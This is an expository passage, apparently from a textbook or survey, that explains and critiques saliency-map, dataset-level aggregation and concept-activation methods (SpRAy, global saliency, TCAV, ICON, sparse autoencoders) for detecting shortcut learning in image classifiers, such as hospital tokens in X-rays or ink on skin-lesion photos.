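Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this question by averaging over simple models. An example is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline distribution has mean 0 and mean square m between 0.5 and 1. The slope at 1 is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution, a(1 − m) − 1, is positive only when a is above 1/(1 − m), which is always more than 2. The two signs disagree for every a between 0.5 and 2, so they disagree at least 28% of the time. The failures are therefore not confined to rare,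 contrived functions, though these curves are much simpler than a trained image classifier.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, and photographs in ten classes). For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output responded. The first task was to tell whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did. The second was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive, as a stand-in for finding spurious features.

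SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images.

The image result is weak evidence about hospital tokens because each feature was a single pixel, and a method could fail on single pixels but still detect a token made of hundreds. Bilodeau and colleagues sampled only 10 pixels to keep the computation manageable. One pixel hardly affects most classifications, so the task was to predict the direction or relative size of very small effects. When they varied a feature by less than 1% of its range, the output sometimes did not change. The plain gradient also performed near chance on images, even though the theorem does not apply to it. The choice of task may therefore explain more of the result than completeness and linearity do.

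Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so it also applies to regions. They construct two networks that respond differently to changes in the group, but each pixel in the group has the same attribution in both networks. We therefore can't tell the networks apart by adding up the attributions over the token either.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and running the network on altered inputs until it is answered. They analyse a simple test for whether the score can rise by at least ε when one feature increases by up to δ. The test draws n random values of the feature in that range and reports a dependence if the score rises at any of them. If the score never rises, the test is never wrong. If it does rise by ε somewhere, and can't change faster than L per unit, the probability of noticing is

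1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

This is because a peak of height ε must be at least 2ε/L wide at its base. The formula assumes the peak lies well inside the range. If the peak is at the edge, only half of it falls inside the range, and 2ε becomes ε.

Testing every joint change of several pixels takes many more runs of the network. For ten pixels, the ratio 2ε/(Lδ) is raised to the tenth power. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, a 90% chance of noticing the peak takes about 22,000 runs, close to the roughly 20,000 that Bilodeau and colleagues give. If the peak is in a corner of the range, it takes about 22 million runs.

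Someone who already suspects the token can test only the token by running the model on the original X-ray and on a copy with the token painted out. Two more runs, one with the text painted out and one with both marks painted out, show whether either mark can substitute for the other. The result still depends on how natural the painted area looks, as with deletion, but it doesn't depend on a saliency method. A saliency map may still help someone notice that the token is worth testing.

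### Useful attributions cannot always be stable

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved a related result about explanations that tell people how to change a decision. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if it points toward a change of at most δ that would improve the output enough, whenever such a change exists. They call it robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input. For any reasonable definition of "enough", there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

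For the model f(x) = x², an attribution that varies continuously with x can't always show which way to move x to raise the output. Suppose someone wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. Moving left works if x is at most 0.25, and moving right works if x is at least −0.25. To point in a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work.

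Fokkema and colleagues consider an automatic check that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the two are equally bright, lightening or darkening the background would help. But at that point the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all give a map of zeros, which suggests that no change would help.

A stability test would penalise a map for switching from "lighter" to "darker" after a tiny change in the picture, even though both pieces of advice are correct, so a sudden change in a map is not always a defect. The theorem doesn't apply to every model. For instance, there is no conflict if every mixture of two acceptable inputs is also acceptable (the acceptable inputs form a convex set). For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting all the useful directions instead of one. The explanation for the profile picture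 would then list both a lighter and a darker background, and the list could stay the same when the picture changed slightly.

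## Combining saliency maps across a dataset

Checking whether the pneumonia classifier generally relies on the token requires many saliency maps, and nobody can carefully inspect 10,000 of them. Several methods therefore combine the maps of many images into one finding about the classifier.

Combining maps removes some errors and leaves others. Suppose the map of image i gives the token a saliency of

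aᵢ = tᵢ + b + eᵢ,

where tᵢ is the token's true contribution, b is an error that the saliency method makes on every image, and eᵢ is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average over n images is the average contribution plus b, with a random error of about σ/√n. With σ = 0.2 and 400 images, the random error shrinks to 0.01. But if the method adds 0.1 to every token because tokens are bright, the average is still 0.1 too high. Speckle and LIME's sampling error therefore largely average out, whereas a tendency to highlight bright objects or sharp edges does not. Averaging can also hide a real effect. If the token raises the score in half of the images and lowers it equally in the other half, its average contribution is zero.

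One way to remove the error b is to compute the same average for a second classifier that doesn't depend on the token, then subtract it from the first classifier's average. This cancels b if the method makes the same error on both classifiers.

### Counting suspicious maps

The simplest approach is to look at a sample of maps and count how many highlight features that shouldn't affect the classification. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained five networks on photographs of doctors and nurses, with a different mix of men and women for each network. For each network, they examined 200 Grad-CAM maps and counted those that highlighted the face, the hair or other features associated with one sex.

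| Men to women among doctors in training (reversed for nurses) | Accuracy gap between the sexes, in points | Suspicious maps out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 38 |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 40 |
| 1:1 | 4.0 | 32 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 36 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 38 |

The gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over the two occupations. (Tong and Kagal give 2.0 for the balanced network, but their accuracies for the four groups imply 4.0.) The number of suspicious maps hardly changes with the gap. The most biased network produced 38 and the balanced one 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the balanced network produced suspicious maps because a network can respond to a face without the person's sex changing the prediction. Without the balanced network for comparison, the 38 maps would have looked like clear evidence of bias.

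A better measure compared error rates between groups, using only the suspicious maps. It was 59.6 for the network trained only on male doctors and female nurses, and 10.8 for the balanced one. But it requires recording each person's sex, and anyone with that information can compute the accuracy gap directly.

### Global saliency

Global saliency replaces the judgement by eye with a measurement. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, start with a mask A that marks the artefact's pixels in an image, and average the saliency g over those pixels:

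m = (1/|A|) × Σ g(p), summed over the pixels p in A

They then average m over many images. For example, a photograph of a skin lesion might have 10,000 pixels and a total saliency of 0.9, of which 0.3 falls on 500 pixels of surgical ink. The ink has a saliency of 0.3/500 = 0.0006 per pixel, and the other 9,500 pixels have 0.6/9,500, or about 0.000063 each, so the ink has about 9.5 times as much saliency per pixel as the rest of the image.

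The ratio depends on the size of the mark. If the same 0.3 were spread over 1,000 ink pixels, the ratio would fall to 4.5, although the ink would still account for a third of the total. The average per pixel shows how concentrated the saliency is, and the sum shows how much of the score the map assigns to the ink. Measuring how much the artefact matters across the dataset also requires counting the images that contain it, because the average inside a mask leaves out images without one.

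Scores from different images are not automatically comparable. With a method that satisfies completeness, an image with a score of 0.9 has more saliency to distribute than one with a score of 0.5, so its ink may get a higher value even if the ink's share is the same. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* adjusts for this by dividing by the average over the whole image:

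r = (saliency on the object / total saliency) × (area of the image / area of the object)

For the ink, r = (0.3/0.9) × (10,000/500), or about 6.7. This is lower than 9.5 because the whole-image average includes the ink. The ratio can be misleading if the map has both positive and negative values. If the total were 0.01 because evidence for and against the class nearly cancelled, r would be 600 for the same ink.

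### Ink on skin lesions

Pfau and colleagues applied global saliency to 12,563 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. Doctors had marked many of the lesions with ink to show where to take a biopsy. A second network, trained on 300 masks made with simple colour rules, produced the ink masks. On review, its masks looked as good as a person's for 95% of images.

They trained the same type of network on three versions of the data. In the original version, the share of images with ink ranged from 48% for nevi (moles) to 76% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of skin. In the second, 66% of the images in each class had ink, so the presence of ink gave no information about the diagnosis. The third contained only images with ink.

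The saliency on ink differed more between classes in the first network than in the other two, as one would expect if that network had learned a spurious correlation. But the evidence is weak, because balancing the ink rates reduced the variance between classes only from 0.007 to 0.003, which was not a statistically significant difference (P = 0.33).

The saliency of ink also doesn't match how often ink appears in each class. Ink had the highest saliency for melanoma, and possibly also for nevi and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. These three classes have the lowest ink rates in the original data, at 58%, 48% and 58%. A network that had learned only the ink rates would treat ink as evidence for actinic keratosis and against melanoma. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink resembles the dark pigment of melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, but did not test this. Differences in the ink itself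 seem to matter little, because a network trained on images showing only the ink reached 28% accuracy, no better than always guessing the most common class.

The strongest evidence of a fault came from changing the images. Pfau and colleagues replaced everything except the ink with the image's average colour, which removed the lesion. The network trained on the original data kept its prediction for 52% of the images. The network trained with equal ink rates switched to the class "Other" for 79%, so it kept its prediction for at most 21%. Some unchanged predictions may be a default response to an unnatural image rather than to ink. Still, both networks were tested on the same altered images, and their predictions differed much more clearly than their saliency did.

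They also tested whether saliency on ink predicts errors. They started with the images that had the least saliency on ink, added the rest in increasing order, and measured accuracy as the set grew. Accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis and fell for the other classes, which is consistent with a network that uses ink as a sign of those two diseases. The reported correlations, 0.81 and −0.89, make this evidence look stronger than it is, because each set contains all the images in the previous one.

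The results depended on the saliency method and on how the maps were combined. Besides the average, Pfau and colleagues computed the share of the top 2% of pixels that fell on ink. Rescaling a map doesn't change this share. They computed both measures with Grad-CAM and with a variant of gradient times input. The variant with the top-pixel share predicted errors best, but did not distinguish the network trained on the original data from the other two. Two of the four combinations did not predict errors at all.

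Saliency values are difficult to compare between models even when the method approximately satisfies completeness. The networks trained with equal ink rates and with ink in every image had indistinguishable distributions of confidence but significantly different distributions of saliency values. Pfau and colleagues therefore recommend normalising the values separately for each model. This puts the maps on a common scale but also removes any real difference between models in the overall magnitude of their saliency values.

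### Clustering maps with SpRAy

Global saliency can only measure an artefact that someone already suspects and can mark in the images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to look for unexpected patterns, and described it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It requires no mask and no list of suspects:

1. Compute an LRP map for each image of one class.
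2. Shrink each map to a grid of, for example, 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is about the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Divide the maps into groups that have many links within them and few between them.
5. Look at the images and maps in each group.

In step 4, the program computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W. W is the matrix of link strengths wᵢⱼ between maps i and j, and D is the diagonal matrix of each map's total link strength. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups.

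Suppose four maps have a link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups are seldom completely separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The jump from 0.095 to 2, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.095 has one sign for the first pair of maps and the opposite sign for the second pair, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can separate them. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of L to compare datasets of different sizes.

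They analysed two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that uses statistics of small image patches. Their average precisions for horses were similar, at 81.6% and 80.5%, so nobody could tell from the test results that they worked differently.

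For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse images. In one, the maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. In the other two, they highlighted a copyright tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse images. Removing the tag from a horse picture made the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to a picture of a sports car made the classifier predict a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's predictions. Clustering the photographs instead of the maps produced no such groups, which suggests that the groups came from the classifier's behaviour and not just from similarities between the pictures.

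Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the tag by looking at individual maps, so this result shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault. Their aeroplane result is better evidence that it can find a new one. The network needed square images, so a program had padded them by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced a uniform strip of blue sky. Inspecting maps from all 20 classes by eye had not revealed a problem, but SpRAy found large eigengaps for aeroplanes, and one group of maps highlighted the strips. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

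### What the clusters depend on

The copyright tag produced two groups because it appeared in different places in upright and wide pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) criticises SpRAy for comparing where the relevance is rather than what is there. Suppose three X-rays have saliency maps with a total relevance of 1 each. Two have all of it on the token, one in the top left cell and the other in the bottom right. The third has 0.1 in each of ten lung cells. The squared distance between the two token maps is 1² + 1² = 2, but the squared distance from either one to the lung map is 1² + 10 × 0.1² = 1.1. SpRAy would therefore treat a diagnosis based on the token as more similar to one based on the lung than to another based on the token.

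Delzer and Bender recommend using relevance maps from a deeper layer when the features overlap or have no fixed position, as with a background texture and a colour cast. Units in deeper layers tend to respond to whole features, so maps can be similar because the same unit was important. People can't view these maps as pictures, though, so they have to work out from the images what the members of a group have in common.

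Rare artefacts are another problem. With 1,000 maps, k is about 7. If only three maps highlight the token, each can link to at most two other maps that do, so it must also link to at least five that don't, and the three can't form a separate group. This may be one reason Delzer and Bender found SpRAy's group labels unreliable when the groups differed greatly in size.

SpRAy also doesn't measure how much a feature matters. The size of a group shows how many images have a similar map, but every prediction in the group might have been the same without the highlighted feature. And if the saliency method always highlights sharp edges, the groups may reflect the layout of the photographs instead of the classifier's behaviour. Clustering the photographs as well can help check for this, but changing the suspected feature, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag, is more conclusive.

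### Skull-stripping in Alzheimer's scans

Researchers often remove the skull from brain scans before training a classifier, which leaves the brain on a black background. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl et al., 2025) combined saliency maps across scans to find out whether this step, called skull-stripping, changes what the classifier learns.

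They used 990 scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. They trained small convolutional networks on eight versions of the data, with and without the skull. For six versions, they turned every point brighter than a threshold white and the rest black, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter but preserved shapes. The table shows accuracy for four versions, on test scans from the same database and on scans from two Austrian studies.

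| Training images | Same database | Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull removed | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull removed, black and white, lowest threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull removed, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |

On the original database, removing the contrast hardly affected accuracy after skull-stripping. The averaged LRP maps highlighted the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the brain's outline, which skull-stripping makes easy to see, and they call this a shortcut.

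This case is less clear than a hospital token, because the brain does shrink in Alzheimer's disease. The black-and-white results also come from networks trained on those images, so they show that the outline is enough for the diagnosis, but not that a network trained on normal contrast uses only the outline. The Austrian scans provide better evidence of a fault. On those scans, the advantage of removing the skull fell from 10.5 points to 0.6, and two of the networks that depended most on the outline did little better than chance. Tinauer and colleagues found that skull-stripping had left systematically different brain volumes in the two sets of scans, which could explain the drop.

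The averaged maps are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. Tinauer and colleagues used a version of LRP that passes down only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues found that such versions give nearly the same map for every class. Skull-stripping also creates a sharp edge around the brain, and many saliency methods tend to highlight such edges. Averaging more scans would not remove either problem.

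SpRAy contributed little to the main finding. Tinauer and colleagues showed its groupings in detail for three networks, and the groups matched the diagnosis for only one of them. That network was trained on whole-head images converted to black and white at the highest threshold. One group of its saliency maps highlighted parts of the skull, an unexpected basis for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease.

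Differences in position are less of a problem for SpRAy on brain scans than on photographs, because software can align the brains. A related study by the same group, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), warped the maps to a standard brain before clustering them, so the same point in two maps represented about the same part of the brain.

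### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens name the parts of each image, so that a watermark counts as the same feature in any corner. A segmentation model outlines parts such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". Their program then ranks the parts by the absolute value of their average saliency and lists them in a Segment Attribution Table (SAT). Combining the tables of many images shows which parts usually rank highest.

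Someone has to supply the part names, and Hinns and Martens did this by asking ChatGPT for twelve parts typical of each class and editing the lists. The segmentation model can also choose parts by itself, but it may miss the artefact, mislabel it or outline a whole object instead of its parts.

Ranks make images and models easier to compare because they don't depend on the scale of the map, but they discard the size of the differences. In one set of watermarked images, the watermark had an average saliency of 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051. Values of 0.0052 and 0.0051 would have produced the same order. The table also doesn't show whether a part counted for or against the class, because it uses absolute values.

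How missing parts are ranked can greatly change the result. Suppose a watermark appears in 20 of 100 images and ranks first in each of them, and every image has 11 other parts. Its average rank over those 20 images is 1. Hinns and Martens also average over all 100 images, ranking a missing part just below the last one found. The watermark then ranks twelfth in the other 80 images, and its average rank is (20 × 1 + 80 × 12)/100 = 9.8. Hinns and Martens use this second average in their significance tests, so a rare artefact can look unimportant. They therefore also report the first average and the number of images that contain each part.

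This rule can also make saliency methods appear to agree. Six methods gave similar rankings for pictures of chihuahuas, but Hinns and Martens point out that any part the segmentation model misses ranks last under every method. The agreement therefore comes partly from the segmentation.

### What the tables found

Hinns and Martens first examined VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet. For chihuahuas, the eyes ranked highest, followed by other parts of the face, which is reasonable for telling dog breeds apart.

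They then trained two networks on photographs of people climbing, diving, fishing and doing other activities. The first network's training images showed each activity in a typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing. The second network's training images also included other settings. In the three classes they examined, the second network gave more saliency to the person and generally less to the rock, water or sea. But the person ranked first in only one of the six combinations of network and class. This could mean that both networks relied on the setting or that they recognised the activity from equipment, and the tables alone aren't enough to tell which.

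A controlled test used pictures of horses and zebras. Hinns and Martens put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures and trained networks with different proportions of watermarked zebras. They then compared accuracy on test images with and without watermarks:

- From about 15% watermarked zebras, the watermark ranked high in the tables.
- At 25%, its average rank was about 2.3, but accuracy differed by only 3.6 points between the two sets of test images.
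- As the proportion rose further, the rank only improved to about 1.5, while the difference in accuracy grew to 50 points. The network then called every picture with a watermark a zebra and every other picture a horse.

The tables therefore revealed the shortcut before it had much effect on accuracy. But accuracy is a crude measure, because it changes only when a prediction flips. Comparing the zebra score with and without the watermark might have revealed the shortcut just as early. The watermark's rank depended on the training data, so it didn't rank high just because the lettering stood out. But the rank was a poor guide to severity, since it changed little between a mild shortcut and a complete one.

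The test shows only that SATs can confirm a fault someone already suspects. Hinns and Martens added "watermark" to the list of parts themselves and put a watermark on every image used for the tables. Someone who didn't suspect a watermark might have left it off the list.

Errors in the saliency maps also affect SATs. Hinns and Martens widened each outline by two pixels because the highest saliency tends to fall on the edges of a part. Small, detailed parts such as eyes and lettering have more edge relative to their area than a flank or a patch of grass, so they may rank too high in every image.

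### Comparing regions with a reference network

A patient's sex can affect a chest X-ray in ways that have no obvious outline or name. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) therefore divides all images into the same regions, ranks the regions by saliency in each image, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It does this for three networks: the one under test, a reference network trained on balanced data, and a network trained to identify the patient's sex.

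The rankings of the test network and the sex network may be similar only because both networks use the chest and ignore the corners. To remove this similarity, Achara and colleagues use regression to predict each ranking from the reference network's ranking, and correlate the prediction errors. A high correlation means the test network differs from the reference network in the same regions as the sex network does.

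They tested this on networks pretrained on ImageNet, using a strong artificial link between sex and fluid around the lungs. Of the 10,000 training X-rays, 9,950 followed the link. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as they weakened the link. They also report that the method works on a vision transformer.

However, the correlation does not reliably measure the amount of bias. In a similar experiment on hair colour and sex in photographs of faces, it fell below zero as the training data became more balanced, rather than approaching zero as expected. Because a correlation does not reflect the size of the differences it compares, even tiny differences between the test and reference networks' rankings can produce a strong positive or negative correlation.

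Achara and colleagues tested for significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, which treats the regions as independent. But they used Grad-CAM, and the last block of ResNet-50, one of their networks, produces only a 7 by 7 grid for a 224-pixel image. They enlarged this grid to the size of the image and divided it into at least 64 regions, so neighbouring regions had similar values partly because of the enlargement. The test therefore probably overstates the significance of the correlations.

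The method requires sex labels, two additional networks and roughly aligned images, but not masks or names. It suits features that affect the same part of every X-ray. If a token appeared in different corners, its effect would be spread over several regions and could be too small to notice in the ranking.

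## Testing for a suspected bias

Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on the token can test for this without saliency maps. A concept test finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the token and measures how sensitive the pneumonia score is to that direction. Another test adds the token to an image or removes it, and measures how the output changes.

### Concept activation vectors

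Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A concept is a feature people can name, such as stripes, and the user defines it with example images. TCAV works on an existing network, unlike concept bottleneck models, which have to predict named concepts before they predict the class. It has five steps:

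1. Collect images that show the concept, such as X-rays with the token, and random images for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images.
4. For each image x of the class under study, compute the derivative of the class score along v, which is S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v. Here a(x) is the layer's activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a class score.
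5. Report the share of these images for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one X-ray is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept would raise the pneumonia score. If the gradient for another is (1, −1), then S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same step would lower the score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 pneumonia X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.8.

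Two sets of random images also produce a vector, though it is meaningless. Across many such vectors, S is positive for an average of about 50 of the 100 X-rays. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore train the concept vector repeatedly, typically 500 times with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5.

The test must be repeated because a single random vector can score far from 0.5. If the chosen layer feeds directly into a linear output, the gradient is the same for every image, so any vector gets a score of exactly 0 or 1. So a score of 0.8 from one run is weak evidence. But with 500 runs, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. For example, a mean score of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2 is 3.4 standard errors above 0.5. The test also uses the same concept images in every run, so it can't show whether other examples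 of the token would give a different result.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested TCAV on four networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The captions were more reliable in some networks' training data than in others'. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely followed that accuracy. People who looked at saliency maps for two of the networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

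A medical example is less convincing. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that the network's score for "mild" was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues connect the two findings. But an aneurysm that raises the score for "mild" explains the error only if it raises the score for "moderate" even more, and TCAV doesn't measure the size of an effect.

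### What a concept vector can pick up by mistake

The vector represents whatever separates the two sets of images. If the X-rays with the token all come from Mount Sinai and the random ones from the NIH, the vector may represent any difference between the hospitals.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show how much the comparison images matter. They trained a network to detect melanoma and computed vectors for clinical signs and for possible artefacts. With random comparison images, the linear classifiers for the clinical signs were only 50–65% accurate, so some of the vectors were close to meaningless. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with comparison images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. The classifiers for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were 80–90% accurate. A ruler may therefore get a more consistent TCAV score than a clinical sign simply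 because its vector is more accurate.

Related concepts can also become entangled. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' artificial datasets, only triangles could be red. The network had to recognise striped triangles, for which colour was irrelevant, but red still got a high TCAV score because its vector resembled the one for triangles. The researchers think it unlikely that the network used red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. That shows the network didn't need red, though red could still have raised its score for striped triangles without changing any decision.

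The result can depend on the layer too. For one shape in the artificial data, one layer indicated a positive influence on the class and the next a negative one, although the linear classifiers were over 93% accurate in both. Nicolson and colleagues measure agreement between layers with

|2 × (share of layers scoring above random − 0.5)|,

which is 1 if all layers agree and 0.5 if one layer in four disagrees. For a network trained on ImageNet, the average over the concepts and classes they tested was 0.868, but 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower. They recommend testing several layers. They also found that a vector can be specific to one part of the image, so if every example shows the token in the top left corner, the test may miss tokens elsewhere.

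More example images don't always make the score more stable. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a concept has almost no influence, S is close to zero and small errors in the vector can change its sign. More images reduce these errors, but S can still fall on either side of zero, and each change of sign switches a vote between 0 and 1. The paper replaces the vote with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With α = 10, S values of 0.02 and −0.02 count as 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 1 and 0, while 0.4 still counts as almost 1.

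One recommendation is to use all the images to compute a single accurate vector. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) recommends several independent runs, each with a modest number of random images. These are compatible, because the original vote count benefits from averaging over runs and the smooth version needs it less. Neither approach corrects a vector that represents something other than the intended concept.

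Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested how often this leads to false alarms. They pasted a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions and audited a network that had never seen the lens in training and so could not have learned to use it. They raised the lens's correlation with melanoma in the audit images from 0.30 to 0.94 by making it more common in the melanoma images. A linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be predicted from a layer's activations, gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance, and two scores based on concept vectors also stayed high. This is probably because the vector for the lens partly represents melanoma when most images with the lens show melanoma.

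An alternative, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the listed concepts and the class label. If two concepts explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes more. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the lens. Across networks trained with the lens in 0 to 90% of melanoma images, the lens's share at the output rose from about 0 to 43%. ICON also reports how much variance the listed concepts leave unexplained, which can be a sign that the list is incomplete. But if the token and the hospital's printed text usually appear together and the network uses both, ICON may assign nearly all the variance they explain to one of them and hide the network's reliance on the other.

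### Adding location and size

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, add a map of where the network detects the concept and an estimate of how much it contributes. They compute the vector by subtracting the average activations for the random images from those for the concept images. Averaging the vector over all positions then gives one weight pₖ for each feature map Aₖ:

concept map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ pₖ Aₖ(i, j))

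This is the Grad-CAM formula with concept weights in place of gradients. The map is therefore the same for every class.

To estimate a concept's contribution to a class, De Santis and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the feature maps, using a baseline of zeros. They multiply each attribution by its concept weight and by the value of the concept map at that position, both scaled to between 0 and 1, and add up the results. Suppose two feature maps have attributions of 0.3 and 0.2 at the token, with concept weights of 1 and 0.25, and the concept map is 0.8 there. That position contributes 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.05) = 0.28. Averaging the totals over many images gives a global explanation. If a concept appears only in some images, they average over only those images, so the result doesn't reflect how common the concept is.

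They tested the method on five networks trained on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with coloured letter tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pictures. They then put the wrong tags on test pictures. The more a network relied on the tags, the more its accuracy fell, and the contributions mostly followed this pattern. TCAV scores for the objects were similar for the first four networks, although the tags affected those networks very differently. TCAV correctly showed that all four were sensitive to the objects, but it couldn't show how easily a tag outweighed the objects.

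The network trained only on tagged pictures classified any picture without a cucumber or taxi tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the zebra tag a contribution of almost zero. However, it keeps only positive attributions when there are more than two classes, so it couldn't show that the other two tags counted against "zebra".

### Obtaining concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts for which someone has collected examples. Other methods extract candidate concepts from the activations, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes how researchers came to see many of these methods as forms of dictionary learning. Dictionary learning approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list called a dictionary.

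Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, build a dictionary of concepts for each class from small image patches, using only non-negative weights. For each misclassified image, they then change the activations in the direction that reduces the error and record which concepts appear or disappear. If a waterbird classifier relies on the background, correcting a missed waterbird should add the water concept, and correcting a land bird mistaken for a waterbird should remove it.

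For example, suppose the correction raises the share of missed waterbirds with an active "sea" concept from 20% to 80%, and lowers it from 90% to 30% among land birds mistaken for waterbirds. Both changes are 0.6, so the concept's bias score, which is their average, is also 0.6. On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 mostly represented backgrounds. The method was less successful on photographs of faces, where the spurious feature for hair colour was the person's sex. Counting only statistically significant correlations, the average correlation with sex was 0.163 for the flagged concepts and 0.124 for the others. The method needs class labels but no group labels. Like any method that learns from errors, it also needs some images in which the shortcut fails.

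Sparse autoencoders learn a much larger dictionary. An encoder turns an activation x into a list z that consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder reconstructs x from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many entries of z. Ideally, each entry then responds to one recognisable feature. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and used it to find features that are unusually common in a class but not needed to recognise it. About 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. Because these percentages describe the dataset and ConceptScope's dictionary comes from CLIP, a classifier trained on ImageNet still has to be tested to see whether it uses the beach.

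The entries don't always match the concepts people have in mind. An autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one entry for stripes and one for bellies. A general entry may also stop responding to cases that a more specific entry covers, so an entry for tokens could ignore one hospital's tokens. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested for such problems in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using pairs of synthetic images that differed in one attribute. Larger dictionaries matched people's labels better across a dataset, but their entries tended to respond less reliably when only the labelled attribute changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

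*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) also examines the connections between concepts in different layers of a vision transformer. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates part of the network's computation. Connection strength is calculated by multiplying the transcoder's weights by how often the two concepts are active together. Replacing the ten most strongly connected concepts for a class with their average values lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22 in CLIP and from 0.76 to 0.62 in DINO, another vision model. Doing the same to random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy to 0.66, so differences of a few points mean little here, but the drop to 0.22 is far larger. The paper describes itself as the first to look for spurious correlations without domain knowledge, although SpRAy did this in 2019.

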